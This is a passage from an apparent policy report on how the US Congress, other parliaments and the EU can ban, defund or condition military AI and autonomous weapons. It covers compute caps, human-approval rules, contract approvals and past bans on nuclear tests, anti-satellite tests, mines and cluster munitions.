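Congress would have very strong legal authority to limit what the military builds. Even John Yoo, who later wrote some of the most expansive Bush-era opinions on presidential power, argued in 1996 that Congress's control of money was its main check on a President's wars. Objections to such laws tend to concern policy rather than constitutionality. In July 2026 the Trump administration strongly opposed a House provision barring the Pentagon from buying certain warships built in foreign shipyards. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) argued that the bar would slow shipbuilding, but did not call it unconstitutional.

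The words "or any other law" matter because if Congress only left the swarm out of one budget, the Pentagon might find money for it elsewhere, including in equipment funds from earlier years. Officials must spend money on the purposes Congress names, but the National Constitution Center notes that they have limited authority to move it between items within an appropriation. The administration also asked for authority to transfer $10 billion in fiscal year 2027.

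Congress can weaken its position by using funding to control something other than what the money buys. Trump's 2025 signing statement objected to clauses that withheld funds until officials reorganised nuclear-weapons offices or delegated certain authorities. A clause that denied fuel to any unit whose commander let drones attack without approval would be a rule about how to fight, and the President would object to it on that ground.

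### No development above a threshold

A second statute might read: "The Department of Defense may not develop or buy an AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP." It would apply even if a company offered the model for free, and it would remain in force after the budget year ended. (A limit on what companies develop for themselves would rest on other powers of Congress.)

The President could argue that he needs the best available software to defend the country. That is a good reason to veto the bill or ask Congress for an exception, but a weaker reason to disobey the law, because he commands the forces Congress has provided and has no separate power to equip them. Congress set a similar limit earlier when it banned research into low-yield nuclear weapons.

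The harder question is who would enforce the threshold. Congress might create an independent board of examiners that the President could not overrule. Barron and Lederman think Congress can let a tribunal check whether the executive has followed a legal standard, but they doubt that it can give distinctly military judgments to officials the President does not control. A board that counted FLOP would probably be acceptable, but one that decided whether a model was "too dangerous for war" would be much more vulnerable to constitutional challenge. Congress would do better to write the standard into the statute and let officials who answer to the President apply it. The Supreme Court's ruling in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) also bars Congress from giving the final decision to one of its own committees.

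### No attack without a person's approval

A third statute might read: "No member of the armed forces may use an autonomous weapon system to kill unless a person has approved the attack." Members of Congress are already considering similar rules. In July 2026 Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced a bill that would leave the final decision to use lethal force to humans, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). A Senate draft would forbid AI to use lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

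The Senate version is easier to defend because it constrains commanders far less than a flat requirement of approval for every attack would. It borrows the flexible standard in the Pentagon's policy, and *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) finds that the Senate version largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons.

Even the flat rule is probably constitutional. Mansour argues that Congress can use its power to regulate the land and naval forces to enact rules of engagement, the standing instructions on when troops may use force. The rule would also leave commanders free to choose their targets, timing and tactics. *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the AI policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly argues that such a rule need not take away a commander's authority to fight.

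Mansour also describes a test by the legal scholar Dan Maurer, who reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. Maurer presumes that discretionary operational decisions belong to the President, while Congress may regulate how the forces carry out their legal obligations. Supporters of the third statute could argue that human approval is a way of carrying out the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. A President could answer that how far to trust a machine in a particular fight is an operational decision. The approval rule fits both descriptions, so Maurer's test doesn't settle whether Congress may impose it.

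The administration criticized a milder House provision but made no constitutional objection to it, which is some evidence of how it sees the issue. Section 1524 of the House authorization bill would dictate parts of the Pentagon's update to its autonomous-weapons policy and require it to measure "human involvement". The Office of Management and Budget called the section imprecise and overly bureaucratic. In the same document, the office raised a commander-in-chief objection to section 903, which would require 60 days' notice before changes to the military's regional commands. The administration might still make a constitutional objection if Congress banned unapproved attacks outright.

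This is where the constitutional objection starts to bite. Suppose forty missiles are approaching an American ship, and its crew have time to approve the interception of only five. If an operator could switch on the defences once for the whole attack, the rule would cause little trouble. If the operator had to approve each interception, the President could plausibly claim that Congress had prevented the ship from defending itself. (The rule as worded covers only weapons used to kill, but some of those missiles might be aircraft with pilots.)

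An exception for such cases would make the statute much safer. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes giving a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for operational commanders and exclusions for time-critical situations. If Congress left out an exception, executive lawyers would probably read one into the law. Barron and Lederman think a President may legitimately seek clarification that a bill contains implied exceptions for sudden attacks, and Presidents have long read war statutes in this practical way.

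### A ban that binds in the middle of a battle

Suppose American troops are defending a port under siege with autonomous drones. In the third week, Congress overrides a veto and orders the troops to switch the drones off at midnight.

Scholars who favour Congress disagree about whether it could pass a law like this. Mansour cites Jules Lobel, who would let Congress override the President on everything except the power to command. His view casts doubt on the law, because the law gives particular troops an order in a particular battle. Mansour also cites Saikrishna Prakash, who suggests that the commander in chief has no exclusive military powers, in which case Congress may well have the power to pass the law.

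A general rule would be easier to defend, even in wartime. If Congress banned unapproved drone attacks throughout the war, starting the next month, the President would still decide where to send troops and whether to hold the port. Congress has restricted wartime operations before. In 1973 it cut off money for American combat in and around Indochina, and President Nixon stopped bombing Cambodia by the deadline.

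A President might also claim an emergency power to break the law. Barron and Lederman accept that he would have some basis for this if breaking the law were actually necessary to preserve the nation, though they find that no President has had to test the claim. They also find some precedent for acting against a statute in an emergency while Congress is out of session. Neither exception fits the port well, because Congress was in session and had considered this very battle. The President's best argument would be that Congress had tried to command the garrison itself, and that argument is strong enough to make the law's validity doubtful.

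Congress's constitutional authority is therefore strongest when it limits what the military owns and weakest when it directs a fight already under way. This gives capability limits a constitutional advantage over limits on use, although they are often harder to measure.

### Why courts seldom decide

A court can rule only when someone with a concrete injury brings a case, as the owners of a seized ship did in *Little v. Barreme* (1804). Congress had authorised the navy to capture American ships sailing *to* French ports, but President John Adams's administration told captains to stop ships sailing *from* them as well. The Supreme Court held a captain liable for following the broader instructions.

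A breach of an AI cap might not injure anyone who could sue. Members of Congress generally cannot sue just because a President has ignored their law. In *Campbell v. Clinton* (2000), a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by members who objected to the bombing of Yugoslavia. A foreign family whose relative died in a drone strike would face other obstacles, including secrecy and judges' reluctance to review military decisions abroad. Barron and Lederman expect most cases that reach court to involve the rights of Americans or of people in American custody, and they expect judges to decide those cases narrowly, without ruling on how far Congress may regulate a battlefield.

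Courts are more likely to hear disputes over purchasing rules, because a company that lost a contract could complain that the winning system exceeded the legal threshold. A soldier facing court-martial for an unapproved attack could argue that the statute requiring approval was unconstitutional, but only if the President's own officers chose to prosecute.

When no court decides, the President's reading of the law usually prevails. Mansour traces this to the idea that each branch must interpret the Constitution for itself, and finds that Presidents' broad claims have historically prevailed even where Congress shared the power. Ruhl (2026), in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, blames Congress's silence as well as the courts' retreat. Ruhl argues that the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law meant to keep Presidents from starting wars alone, now mainly imposes a minimal reporting requirement.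 An AI cap that required only reports could also fail to restrain the President.

Congress can still investigate and withhold money. Legal 500 reports that Democrats, who will control both chambers in the next Congress, have pledged intense oversight of Pentagon contracts. Their investigators could look for a forbidden drone in purchase orders and test records. They would usually need the military's own logs to find out whether an operator approved a particular strike.

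## What other parliaments and the European Union may forbid

American voters choose Congress and the President separately, so each can resist the other. British, German and Japanese governments depend on the support of the lower house of parliament, so their own side can usually vote down a cap on military AI, and ministers seldom need a constitutional argument against one. France has both a directly elected President and a government that the National Assembly can remove.

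### The United Kingdom

The UK Parliament can pass any statute, and the courts cannot strike one down. An Act banning the Ministry of Defence from owning drones that can select their own targets would be valid law.

Without such an Act, ministers run defence largely under the royal prerogative, powers that the monarch once exercised personally. Ministers can send troops abroad, choose equipment and write rules of engagement without a vote in Parliament. But a statute overrides the prerogative where the two conflict. Britain's highest court confirmed this in 1920, in a case about a London hotel that the army had taken over during the First World War.

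Ministers can also block a bill that affects the prerogative, because such a bill needs the monarch's consent to complete its passage and the monarch follows ministers' advice. In 1999 the Queen withheld consent from a backbencher's bill that would have required Parliament's approval for military action against Iraq, and the bill went no further. Ministers could block a backbench bill on how commanders may use drones in the same way.

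Parliament must also regularly renew its consent for the armed forces to exist in peacetime, a rule that the UK government's *Armed Forces Bill 2026* page traces to the Bill of Rights of 1688. It now does this by renewing the Armed Forces Act 2006 every five years. In between, ministers need a yearly order to keep the Act in force, as the armed forces minister, Luke Pollard, told MPs (Hansard (2025)). The latest bill, which the Commons sent to the Lords on June 23, 2026, would extend the Act to the end of 2031, according to a UK government memorandum.

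The yearly order is a poor tool for capping a weapon. MPs can normally only accept or reject it, and the Act it renews mainly provides for military discipline. If they rejected it, commanders would lose their legal power to discipline soldiers, but the ministry would still own its drones.

The five-yearly bill is more promising because members can amend it and some version of it has to pass. An MP could try to attach a clause on autonomous weapons, much as members of Congress do with the NDAA. But the long title of the UK Parliament's *Armed Forces Bill* (2026) covers matters such as reserve forces, visiting forces and military remains, and does not mention weapons. The officials who advise on amendments might therefore consider such a clause outside the bill's scope.

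Parliament's most detailed work on the subject is *Proceed with Caution*, a December 2023 report by a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems. The committee wanted the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons and seek an international ban on AI in nuclear command and control. It also called for Parliament to have a larger role in decisions on autonomous weapons, according to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution*. *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), by the British campaign group Drone Wars, describes the report as hardly radical and the committee's members as part of the political and security establishment. Even so, the committee concluded that the government must build human control into every stage of a system's life, starting with its design.

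The government accepted much of this in principle but would not adopt a definition, and it maintained that existing humanitarian law was an adequate basis for regulating these weapons (Ministry of Defence, *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords*, 2024). Peers debated the report in April 2024 on a motion that the House "takes note" of it (Hansard, *Friday 19th April 2024*, 2024), which does not commit ministers to anything. Later that year, the Ministry of Defence issued internal rules on dependable AI, which it can rewrite without a vote. Britain therefore entered 2026 much like the United States, with its limits on autonomy set by departmental policy, even though its Parliament has more legal freedom than Congress to impose such limits.

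### Germany's approval of large contracts

The Bundestag, Germany's elected lower house, could ban a class of weapon by ordinary statute. Unlike British judges, the Federal Constitutional Court could strike the law down. Article 87a of the Basic Law, the German constitution, requires the federation to establish armed forces for defence, so the court might object to a cap that left those forces unable to defend the country. A ban on one kind of drone would be very unlikely to have that effect.

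Germany's constitution may already limit autonomous weapons. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because the state would have treated innocent passengers as mere objects and violated their dignity. Some lawyers make the same argument about machines that kill without human judgment. The argument is harder to apply to enemy soldiers, because the ruling was about innocent people and did not address the law of war.

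The Bundestag has a more practical power over individual purchases. Under section 54(3) of the federal budget code, the defence ministry must submit procurement, development and operating contracts worth more than €25 million to the budget committee. A contract has no legal effect until the committee approves it, so if officials signed a €400 million contract for a drone swarm without approval, the manufacturer could not enforce it.

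*Verträge mit einem Finanzvolumen von über 25 Millionen Euro* (2024), a paper by the Bundestag's research service, dates the practice to a committee decision in May 1981, made partly because of cost overruns on the Tornado combat aircraft. The Bundestag made the practice law only in 2022. The government's draft would have covered only contracts funded from a new special fund for the armed forces, and did not specify what would happen if officials signed one without approval. The committee extended the rule to the ordinary defence budget and added the provision that suspends unapproved contracts.

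The same paper finds that the wording and purpose of the law both indicate that the ministry must hand over a contract's attachments as well as its main text. This could matter a great deal for military AI, because an attachment would normally specify what the targeting software must be able to do. It also discusses limits on what parliament may demand, including a protected core of executive decision-making, the security of the state and the rights of third parties such as suppliers.

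*Germany's Defence Procurement* (2026), a running record by the trade site Großwald, lists 103 submissions to the committee in 2025, worth more than €83.5 billion, and 68 decided in 2026 by November 4. The committee approves most submissions, often with binding conditions. In April 2026 it paused an order for tank containers after the unit price rose 105%. In July it approved four frigates on condition that the ministry report every quarter and keep to the delivery date.

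The Bundestag's budget committee has also set such conditions on attack drones. In February 2026 it approved Germany's first, in contracts with Helsing and Stark Defence worth a combined €536 million, according to AFP's *German MPs approve military drones deal with start-ups Stark, Helsing* (2026). The contracts included options worth billions more. The committee capped each contract at €1 billion and required a new approval for orders beyond that, according to Table.Media's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026). The committee could use the same method to limit capability rather than spending, by approving the money only if the software cannot attack a target that no person has selected.

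The €25 million threshold leaves a gap, because a separate €5 million contract for new targeting software could give thousands of existing drones a forbidden ability without going to the committee. Large software contracts do go to the committee. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 31. Sitzung* (2026), a defence committee agenda for July 8, lists the fourteenth amendment to a contract under HERKULES, the armed forces' main IT programme. The whole procedure may also disappear. Großwald reports that in September 2026 Thomas Röwekamp, the Christian Democrat who chairs the defence committee, proposed replacing the approvals with a parliamentary body that would oversee planning.

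### How Germany held back armed drones

Germany's long argument over armed drones shows how this control works. It began with a public hearing in 2014, according to *Heron TP in Israel* (2022). By then the air force was flying unarmed Heron 1 drones in Afghanistan. The ministry wanted to lease the larger Heron TP from Israel and arm it, partly to protect German patrols and camps.

Germany's Social Democrats opposed leasing drones that could carry weapons during the 2017 election campaign. They then agreed to the lease in coalition talks with Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats, on condition that it did not include arming the drones. In 2018 the Bundestag approved the lease without missiles, and the coalition promised a legal and ethical assessment before arming the drones. Tobias Lindner, a Green member of the budget committee, called the promised debate "a farce", and opposition members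 pointed out that the plan already set aside €50 million for weapons, according to DW's *German MPs approve leasing arms-capable drones*.

The ministry held its promised discussions in 2020. Its report, BMVg (2020), argued that these drones are not autonomous weapons because trained crews control them at all times and can call off a strike. That was correct under the usual definitions. The report did not answer the critics' other objection, that Germany did not need armed drones because hostile action had killed no German soldiers since 2014.

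At the end of 2020 the defence ministry asked for the missiles. The finance ministry, then led by the Social Democrat Olaf Scholz, had to forward the request to the budget and defence committees but did not. The committees therefore never voted on it, and the drones stayed unarmed.

The Social Democrats changed their position after the 2021 election. The coalition agreement that made Scholz chancellor promised to allow the drones to be armed, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 sped up the purchase. The defence ministry argued in a paper seen by AFP that the attack had fundamentally changed European security. In April the committees approved 140 missiles for about €152 million, including 60 for training. Under the conditions in a draft resolution, the Bundestag would have to authorise armed use separately for each area where German forces operate, crews would have to work from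 the area of operations, and targeted killings would remain forbidden.

The debate lasted eight years, but Germany had no drones it could arm until the last four. During those four years, the drones stayed unarmed largely because of coalition politics. The party opposed to arming them had votes its coalition partner needed, and it controlled a ministry that had to process the paperwork. No statute prohibited armed drones, so no law had to be repealed when that party changed its mind.

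The hold also depended on the Heron TP lacking physical weapons, and the missiles ordered in 2022 were due to take up to two years to arrive. A parliament that held back targeting software would gain much less delay, because engineers can install software on thousands of drones in a day. In November 2026 the budget committee approved further weapons for the Heron TP worth more than €250 million, according to Großwald, well above the cost of the original order.

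### Japan's constitutional limit

Japan has something close to a capability limit in its constitution. In Article 9, adopted after the Second World War, the Japanese people renounce war and undertake never to maintain "war potential". Japanese governments have long held that this still permits forces up to the minimum necessary for self-defence. They have concluded that Japan may not own intercontinental ballistic missiles, long-range strategic bombers or attack aircraft carriers, even if it never uses them, because their only purpose is mass destruction in other countries.

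Under the official reading of Japan's constitution, the minimum force needed for self-defence depends on the international situation and the state of military technology. The Diet, Japan's parliament, judges what that minimum is when it debates the yearly budget. If a neighbour fielded a large swarm of autonomous drones, a Japanese government could argue that the minimum now included a similar swarm. This kind of limit therefore loosens as rivals advance, unlike a fixed compute cap, which loosens as developers become more efficient.

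Japanese governments have repeatedly stretched the limit. In 2014 the cabinet decided that Japan could use force to help an ally under attack if Japan's own survival was at stake, and the Diet passed laws to match in 2015. In 2018 the government decided to modify two large helicopter-carrying ships so that F-35B fighter jets could fly from them. It maintained that the ships would not be attack carriers because the jets would not be on board permanently. In 2022 it announced it would acquire missiles able to hit bases in an enemy's territory, and it later agreed to buy up to 400 American Tomahawks. Officials justified this by citing a 1956 government statement that such strikes could be lawful self-defence if Japan had no other way to stop an attack.

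Each step had a legal explanation and required no formal amendment of Article 9. Japanese courts have done little to slow the process. In a 1959 case about the security treaty with the United States, the Supreme Court held that judges should leave such highly political questions to the cabinet and the Diet unless a measure was obviously unconstitutional.

Still, Article 9 has constrained Japan, which has had to defend each new weapon as a form of self-defence and has never acquired strategic bombers or intercontinental missiles. A similar line would be hard to draw for AI. A bomber's range shows what it is for, but the same targeting software can guide a drone over Tokyo Bay or over a foreign capital. Japan told other governments in 2019 that it had no plans to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, but that was a policy, which a cabinet can change more easily than it can reinterpret the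 constitution.

### France and the President

The French constitution makes the President head of the armed forces, while the government directs them and the prime minister is responsible for national defence. In practice the President dominates, especially when the same party holds the presidency and the National Assembly. The government can start a military operation abroad without a vote, but it must inform Parliament within three days and needs its authorisation to continue beyond four months.

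The French parliament's power to legislate is narrower than the British parliament's. Article 34 of the French constitution lists the subjects that belong to statute, and for defence it mentions the "fundamental principles" of its general organisation. Government decrees cover matters outside the list. The government could therefore argue that a statute setting a 10²⁶ FLOP limit on military models was too detailed. Its case against a general ban on a type of weapon would be weaker. Parliament banned anti-personnel mines in 1998 and cluster munitions in 2010, although both laws implemented treaties.

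France's military programming law sets defence plans and spending for several years at a time. The law for 2024 to 2030, which Parliament passed in 2023, planned €413 billion. Like the American authorization act, it doesn't release the money, and each year's budget can depart from it. Parliament could use the programming law to rule out a system or require human approval of attacks, and could then refuse the money in the yearly budget.

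Under Article 49(3) of the constitution, the French government can pass a budget without a vote unless the National Assembly brings the government down with a vote of no confidence. Governments did this for the budgets of 2023, 2024 and 2025. A majority that wanted to block funding for a drone swarm might therefore have to remove the prime minister, and the President would then choose the next one.

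France's current limits on autonomous weapons come from the executive. In 2021 the defence ministry's ethics committee advised against fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted partly autonomous ones that stay under human command. The government took the same position and could abandon it without asking Parliament.

### What the European Union can refuse to fund

The European Union cannot forbid its members' armies to own a weapon. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains "the sole responsibility of each Member State", and the AI Act exempts military systems. Governments can't use the article to escape every EU rule, however. In 2021, in a case about a Slovenian sergeant on guard duty, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law on working time could apply to soldiers doing some ordinary peacetime duties. But a rule on which weapons an army may own would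 concern national security much more directly.

The EU does control what its own money funds. The European Defence Fund pays companies in several countries to research and develop military equipment together, with a budget of €9.453 billion for 2021 to 2027. Article 10(6) of *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) bars funding for the development of lethal weapons that choose and attack people on their own "without the possibility for meaningful human control", with an exception for "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes". Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, calls the regulation the first binding act at EU level to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons.

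This rule bars funding for a capability, but its wording may not exclude every drone swarm. The fund could probably support a swarm with a setting that lets an operator approve each attack, even if a commander could turn the setting off, because the article requires only the *possibility* of control. The rule also covers only strikes against humans, so a swarm built to destroy armoured vehicles might qualify, even though most such vehicles have people inside. The regulation doesn't define "meaningful human control", so the European Commission has to interpret the term when it examines a proposal.

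The fund also excludes projects on weapons that international law already prohibits. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476* reproduces the regulation's recitals, or stated reasons, which say that eligibility should follow developments in international law. If a treaty banned a wider class of autonomous weapons, the fund's exclusion could therefore widen without a new EU vote.

The Commission checks each proposal before it signs a funding agreement, starting from the applicants' ethics self-assessment. Proposals that raise serious concerns can go to a fuller assessment with independent experts, and the Commission must reject those it finds unacceptable. ENAAT (2025), a network of groups opposed to the arms trade, calls the self-assessments "basically a box-ticking exercise". It also objects that the Commission excluded no company under the EU's general financial rules in the 2021 call.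 That is weak evidence of lax checks, since perhaps no applicant deserved exclusion, but the secrecy of the process makes it hard for outsiders to tell.

Even strict checks would not restrict national programmes. The fund's budget averages about €1.35 billion a year, roughly 1% of the €124.7 billion Germany reported in defence spending for 2026. The fund normally pays no more than 20% of the cost of a prototype, or 55% with every available bonus, so governments already have to provide much of the money. A government that wanted a fully autonomous weapon could pay the full cost itself. The regulation expires at the end of 2027, and the exclusion will lapse unless lawmakers include it in whatever replaces the fund.

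### The powers compared

| | Power to ban | Power to refuse money | Power to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Parliament can ban anything by statute, if the government's majority allows it | The Commons votes defence money in large totals and can't easily strike out one programme | Committees question ministers and call witnesses, but ministers can withhold secrets |
| Germany | The Bundestag can ban a class of weapon by statute, subject to the Constitutional Court | The budget committee can block any contract above €25 million | The committee sees those contracts, and the defence committee can open a formal inquiry |
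| Japan | The Diet can pass a statute, and Article 9 already rules out some weapons | The Diet votes the budget each year | Either house can demand records and witnesses, subject to secrecy laws |
| France | Parliament can set general principles, but the government may claim the details | Parliament votes the yearly budget, but the government can force it through | Parliamentary inquiries cannot demand defence secrets |
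| European Union | None over national armed forces | The Commission must refuse Defence Fund money for the excluded weapons | The Commission checks projects that apply to the fund |

Of these bodies, the German budget committee is the best placed to enforce a capability limit. It examines individual contracts before they take effect, when the ministry can still change the specification. But its members would need technical help to judge what a targeting program can do, and the governing parties normally hold a majority on the committee.

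## Earlier laws that stopped or capped a weapon

Legislatures have used these powers before. The US Congress restricted anti-satellite tests in the 1980s, nuclear tests in 1992 and research on small nuclear weapons in 1993. Belgium's parliament banned two kinds of munition before any treaty required it to.

| Law | What it forbade | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| US anti-satellite testing bar, 1985 | Tests against an object in space, as long as the Soviet Union held off too | The House refused to make it permanent in 1988 |
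| US nuclear test law, 1992 | All tests for nine months, most tests until late 1996, then all tests until another country held one | India's tests ended the ban in 1998 |
| Spratt–Furse provision, 1993 | US research and development that could lead to a new nuclear weapon below 5 kilotons | Congress repealed it in 2003 |
| Belgian mine ban, 1995 | Use and purchase of anti-personnel mines, and from 1996 storage | An international treaty followed in 1997 |
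| Belgian cluster munition ban, 2006 | Production, trade and storage | An international treaty followed in 2008 |

### The ban on small nuclear weapons

During the 1991 Gulf War the US Air Force had trouble destroying Iraqi bunkers. It then reportedly asked the Los Alamos laboratory to study a very small nuclear warhead for the job. The Energy Department, which runs the weapons laboratories, began its own study. Representatives John Spratt and Elizabeth Furse persuaded Congress to stop this work in the authorization act for fiscal year 1994.

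The provision, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapon Initiatives*, forbade the Secretary of Energy to conduct "research and development which could lead to the production" of a new low-yield nuclear weapon. It defined low yield as less than five kilotons, a third of the Hiroshima bomb's force. Scientists could still design small test devices, fix safety problems in existing weapons and study what other countries might build.

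Congress limited how small a new weapon could be. The House Armed Services Committee feared that very small warheads would blur the line between conventional and nuclear war. It also wanted to help American diplomats, who were about to negotiate a test ban and an extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. And it doubted that the military needed such warheads when precision-guided conventional bombs kept improving.

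The five-kiloton threshold was clear, but it didn't cover many of the more usable weapons that worried Congress. George Miller, a former weapons director at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, said that the vast majority of designs that would greatly reduce damage to the surroundings had yields above five kilotons. The laboratories could therefore legally work on those designs.

The Energy Department's lawyers had trouble working out what the law allowed, mainly because of the words "could lead to". The Congressional Research Service notes that even a paper study or an experiment with metals might have been illegal if someone could construe it as a step towards production. In March 1999 the department's general counsel advised that the legality of any project was "highly fact dependent". Her advice raised doubts about whether the department could help the Pentagon study ways to attack buried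 targets, and Congress passed a clause the following year to allow it.

The Bush administration asked for the ban's repeal in 2003, complaining that it had a "chilling effect" on scientists. The administration had an obvious interest in saying so, but the clause Congress passed in 2000 suggests the problem was real. Opponents of the ban also argued that no other country had one, and that India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons in 1998 regardless of American restraint. Supporters replied that if the world's strongest military power said it needed new kinds of nuclear weapon, weaker states would conclude that they needed them too. There is little evidence that the ban changed what any other country built.

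The Senate voted 51 to 43 against keeping the whole ban. Senator Jack Reed then proposed to allow research but keep a ban on development engineering, the stage at which designers turn a chosen concept into something a factory can produce. Senator John Warner proposed to lift the ban but require specific authorization from Congress before that stage. Warner's version won and became law. Spratt conceded in the House that the administration had "basically won that argument" over research, according to the Congressional Record. But under either version Congress would have to vote before anyone developed the weapon, so the repeal was a smaller defeat for the ban's supporters than it sounds.

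Congress authorized a low-yield warhead for submarine-launched missiles in August 2018, according to notes in the U.S. Code. That took nearly fifteen years, partly because the military was in no hurry. Linton Brooks, who ran the nuclear weapons programme, said in 2003 that "there is no list of low-yield weapons we're thirsting to develop".

### Tests against objects in space

In the 1980s the US Air Force was developing a small missile that an F-15 fighter could launch at a satellite. The Soviet Union already had an anti-satellite weapon but had stopped testing it. Democrats in Congress wanted the United States to hold back as well, an approach that the Los Angeles Times (1985) called "tacit arms control".

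Congress first imposed a temporary ban on anti-satellite tests, then allowed up to three. Before testing, the President had to give 15 days' notice and certify, among other things, that the United States was negotiating in good faith and that testing was necessary to avert "clear and irrevocable harm to the national security", the Los Angeles Times reported. President Reagan signed the certification in August 1985, and in September the missile destroyed an ageing research satellite. Such conditions do little to restrain a President who wants the weapon, because signing a statement is enough to meet them.

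That December, Congress passed a stricter rule in a large spending act. According to Peace Magazine, it banned tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union kept to its own moratorium. In August 1986 the Air Force responded by firing the missile at a distant star instead, a test it said complied with the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AF Tests New Anti-Satellite Weapon With Shot at Star* (1986). The following month, American missile-defence researchers steered one part of a Delta rocket into another in orbit. The ban did not prevent this collision, which the Secure World Foundation's *U.S. Co-orbital Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) lists as a known or suspected anti-satellite test.

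Still, the test ban hurt the F-15's anti-satellite missile. In March 1986 the White House blamed the ban for many of the programme's problems and complained that the Soviet Union had a monopoly on such weapons (Reagan Library, 1986). By 1988 the administration had given up its plans for more tests, and the House then voted 205 to 197 against continuing the ban indefinitely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Rejects Banning ASAT Tests in Space*. The missile also had cost and technical problems, so the ban was probably only one reason it failed.

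The American restraint had no permanent legal basis after that. In 2008 the navy shot down a failing US spy satellite. The White House banned anti-satellite tests again in 2022 (Hennigan, 2022, *White House Bans U.S. Anti-Satellite Weapons Tests*), but this time as a presidential policy that a successor could drop.

### The halt to nuclear tests

Mikhail Gorbachev announced a halt to Soviet nuclear tests in October 1991. Many members of Congress wanted the United States to follow, while others thought that it still needed tests to keep its weapons safe and reliable. Congress wrote a compromise into section 507 of *Public Law 102-377* (1992), a spending act for energy and water projects:

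- From October 1992 to the end of June 1993, the United States could hold no tests.
- It could then hold up to 15 by September 30, 1996, mainly to check new safety features. The President had to report his plans first, and Congress had 90 days to object.
- After that date it could hold none, but the ban would end as soon as any other country tested.

Congress kept this funding ban from expiring at the end of the budget year by starting it with the word "Hereafter" and applying it to money from any act for any fiscal year.

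Other governments could use seismometers to check compliance, since these pick up all but the smallest nuclear explosions. It was less clear what counted as a test. In 1995 senators argued over hydronuclear experiments, which use ordinary explosives to compress nuclear material and release a very small amount of nuclear energy. Senator James Exon tried to remove a programme of these experiments from the defence bill (Congressional Record).

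The United States used none of its 15 permitted tests because President Clinton extended the halt in 1993. France and China continued testing into 1996 but stopped before the September deadline. The American ban ended under its own terms when India tested in May 1998. An earlier House version would have made an exception only if a former Soviet republic tested, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium*. Congress instead let any country's test end the ban, even though the restriction mainly concerned Russia.

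Clinton still held no nuclear tests, and since then whether the United States tests has depended mainly on the President. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered testing to resume, but his energy secretary soon said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

Congress had also preserved the ability to resume underground tests. Under *50 USC 2531*, about $211 million went towards maintaining that ability and the Nevada test site. After 1996 the laboratories expected to need two to three years to prepare a test once a President ordered one. The law therefore left time for a rival to notice, and for Congress to object, before testing could resume.

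### Belgium's bans on mines and cluster munitions

On March 9, 1995, Belgium became the first country with a comprehensive legal ban on anti-personnel mines. The law defined a mine by what sets it off, covering any device that is placed on, under or near a surface and explodes because a person touches it or comes close.

The ban, which lasted five years and could be renewed, stopped the state from using, acquiring or supplying mines but did not mention storing them. Legislators had left storage out so that the army could keep a few mines for training clearance teams. According to *Wetsvoorstel tot wijziging van de wet van 3 januari 1933* (Van der Maelen, 1995), the army then planned to keep 120,000 of its 340,000 mines for emergencies, even though a Senate committee had already refused to permit emergency use. The defence minister answered that the law didn't formally prohibit storage, and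 Van der Maelen, a Flemish Socialist MP, conceded that the minister was right.

Belgium's parliament closed the gap in June 1996 and gave the state three years to destroy its stocks of land mines (Reyn (1996), in *Letter dated 17 October 1996 from the Permanent Representative of Belgium*). The army finished in 1997, keeping a few thousand mines for training, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Last Belgian Land Mines Destroyed*.

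Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs, called submunitions, over a wide area. In February 2006 the Belgian Chamber approved a ban on any munition that separates from a parent munition to function. In a follow-up bill, *précisant la loi complétant la loi du 3 janvier 1933*, Giet, Bacquelaine and colleagues (2006) accepted the reason for the ban, which was that almost 90% of victims in recent conflicts had been civilians. But they worried that the definition might also cover smoke shells and flares.

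They proposed to exempt those, along with anti-tank munitions whose path and destination the user can control and which a person's presence cannot set off. The weapons law of June 2006 included these exceptions (UFA (2006)). Belgium thus banned crude submunitions but allowed more sophisticated ones. A law on autonomous weapons could do the same if it exempted systems that reliably tell soldiers from civilians, and armies would then have a legal reason to make their software more capable.

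Officials could count the weapons they had to destroy. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy* records 115,210 artillery shells containing about 10.1 million submunitions. The state finished destroying them in August 2010, fourteen months after the law's three-year deadline.

Other governments followed Belgium in banning both weapons, though some have since left the treaties. The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. Belgium also avoided a conflict with its allies. In 2011 a minister told the Belgian Senate that the laws applied only to Belgian forces, so other NATO members could still move banned munitions through the country.

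### Which limits were easier to keep

Weapons tests are easier to verify than laboratory work. Soviet radar could track an American missile towards a satellite, so Moscow could make its own restraint conditional on American restraint. Moscow couldn't see whether a physicist at Livermore had modelled a four-kiloton warhead, so the Spratt–Furse provision gave it little reason to reciprocate. A test ban can also slow development without regulating research, because armed forces are reluctant to rely on a weapon that has never hit a real target.

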